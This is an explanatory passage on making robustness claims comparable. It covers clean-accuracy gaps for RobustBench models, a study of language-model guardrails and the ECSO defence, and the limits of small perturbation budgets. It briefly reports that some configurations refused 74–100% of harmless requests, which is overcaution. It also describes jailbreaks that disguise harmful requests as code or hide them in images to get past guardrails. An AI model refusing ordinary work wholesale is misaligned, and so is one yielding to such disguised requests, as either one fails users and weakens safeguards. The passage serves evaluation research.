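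A method can often gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so a comparison needs both. Papers usually report both, but they rarely report what the same network achieves with ordinary training. Bunzel tried to supply this figure for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table shows how many points, on average, their clean accuracy falls below that of three kinds of undefended model: the best one published, one with a matching architecture, and one with exactly the same architecture.

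| Ranking | Robust models | Best undefended | Matching | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The average gap to an undefended model with the same architecture is therefore 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget. The gap to the best undefended model is much larger, but it combines the loss from the defence with the advantage of newer architectures and, in some cases, huge additional training sets.

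Bunzel's matches are rough. Of the 184 matched models, 94 are paired only with a related architecture, because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact one. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is matched with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

The 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 are probably too high. Bunzel lists the leading CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure Bunzel gives for the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an undefended WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. At least one approximate match seems to use a baseline from the wrong dataset, so the 14.0 points from the ten exact matches are a better guide.

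Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One lists every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, although their average is 87.49%.

Even for the same architecture, there is no single correct undefended baseline. RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel uses 96.0%. A robust model with 93% clean accuracy would therefore lose 1.8 points against the first baseline and 3.0 against the second. Many of the robust models were also trained on millions of synthetic images, which might have improved an undefended network too.

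### What the defence may read during the test

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026), a study of language-model defences, found that differences in the information testers give the defence can also stop results from being comparable.

Guardrails are separate classifiers that check a request before a language model answers it. When a protected system refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model itself declined. Published safety figures normally combine both kinds of refusal. Zhang and colleagues separated them by counting how often the guardrail's fixed refusal message appeared.

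Researchers disguised harmful requests, for example as code for the model to complete, and put one text guardrail in front of two open models. They used 100 requests in each setting.

| What the guardrail reads | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, while an image carries the request | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
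| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A test can easily give the guardrail the plain request, because the benchmark stores it alongside the disguised version. This cannot happen in real use, where an attacker sends only the disguised version. In one case, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with no guardrail, 48% when the guardrail read the disguised version, and 1% when it read the plain request. The guardrail's measured benefit was therefore either 9 or 56 percentage points, depending on which version it read.

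A second defence, ECSO, describes the attached image in words, checks its first answer and can write a new one. Its largest measured benefit was 63 points when the tester supplied the plain request, but 3 points, which is not statistically significant, when ECSO had to work with the disguised one. Nearly all of the effect came from the stage that writes the new answer, because the model was then answering an undisguised question, which it was far more likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues had instead predicted that the plain text would help ECSO to recognise harm.

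A stronger attack would not expose this mistake. The attack, the requests, the defence and the judge were the same in both tests, and only the text inside the defence changed. The usual checks look for anything the tester has held back from the attacker, but here the tester gave the defender too much information, as if an image purifier could look at the original photograph while cleaning the attacked one.

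ECSO's reference implementation also makes the mistake easy to introduce, because it fills every stage from a single prompt field that cannot distinguish the two versions. Zhang and colleagues inspected four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found layouts that make the same mistake easy, but no other published figure inflated by it. A third defence, which votes over paraphrases of the request, scored the same in both tests because it does not depend on reading the attacker's intention.

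Zhang's study also measures how often a system refuses harmless requests, which is its counterpart to clean accuracy. A system that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

### Are small budgets the wrong question?

Even comparable figures can measure something that doesn't matter. Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 and Apruzzese and colleagues in 2022 made this objection to small-norm budgets. Someone who wants to get past a filter has no reason to make only tiny changes, so the 30 points of progress at 8/255 since 2017 may have done little for anyone's security.

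In tests by Nie and colleagues, adversarial training at 8/255 gave a network almost no protection against slight shifts of the pixels. Reznik and colleagues found that robust models still classify unusual images very differently from people.

One response is to test defences against several attack types at once, as *MultiRobustBench* (2023) does for CIFAR-10. The network with the best average performance was trained on three budgets together, 8/255 for L-infinity, 128/255 for L2 and 2000/255 for L1, which caps the sum of all changes. The second-best network was trained only on L2 changes, with a million synthetic images, so robustness to one kind of change can partly carry over to others.

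Testing against several attacks creates another problem of comparison, because a model can do well on average and fail badly against one of them. *MultiRobustBench* therefore has a separate worst-case ranking. It accepts only the kinds of model that RobustBench accepts, which excludes purification and randomised defences.

The other response is to justify the small budget as a minimum test, as Carlini and colleagues do. They assume that a model which fails this test will also fail against a less restricted attacker. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed, because attackers in the real world don't always have every option the test allows. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign, for example, cannot adjust every pixel in the camera's image, so a model could resist the sticker and still fail at 8/255.

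A better argument for small budgets is that they make claims refutable. Anyone can check whether an altered image stays within 8/255, as the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed, and a successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. A vaguer threat model would be more realistic, but two teams would soon disagree about what counts as an attack. Small budgets are therefore useful for comparing training methods, though the objection to them is correct that they are a poor way to decide whether a product is secure. Many papers move from comparing methods to discussing product security in their introductions.

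### Language models have no agreed budget

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that robustness is harder to evaluate for language models because there is no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. An attacker can rewrite the entire request, translate it, or spread it over several messages. No simple distance measure distinguishes small changes from large ones, so two teams may both report an "attack success rate" after testing against very different attackers.

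Attack success is also harder to define for language models, because someone has to decide whether a long answer is harmful, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, then repeated the scoring with three other judges from three companies. The direction and significance of every comparison stayed the same, but the absolute success rates depended on the judge. Rates from papers that used different judges therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

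Results from commercial models can also drift between test dates. Zhang and colleagues put the drift at 0 to 10 points, which is as large as some of the real benefits they measured, so they reran four of their comparisons with both settings in a single session and on the same prompts. Nobody can download last year's version of a commercial model to repeat a test, as researchers still can with Mądry's network from 2017. Comparisons within one study, on the same day and with the same judge, are the most reliable evidence available for commercial models.

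### What a comparable claim reports

Two robustness claims are comparable only if a reader can find all of the following for both:

- the dataset, the number of test images and the exact budget, written as 8/255 and not 0.031
- the attack's loss, steps and restarts, with AutoAttack where it applies and an attack designed for the defence
- the network's size and every image added to training, with synthetic images counted separately
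- the weight decay, batch size, learning rate and training length, with the same tuning effort for the baseline
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and which images it used
- clean accuracy, next to that of the same network after ordinary training on the same images
- results from several training runs, and a file showing which test images each network got right
- for a defence with several parts, the exact input that each part received during the test
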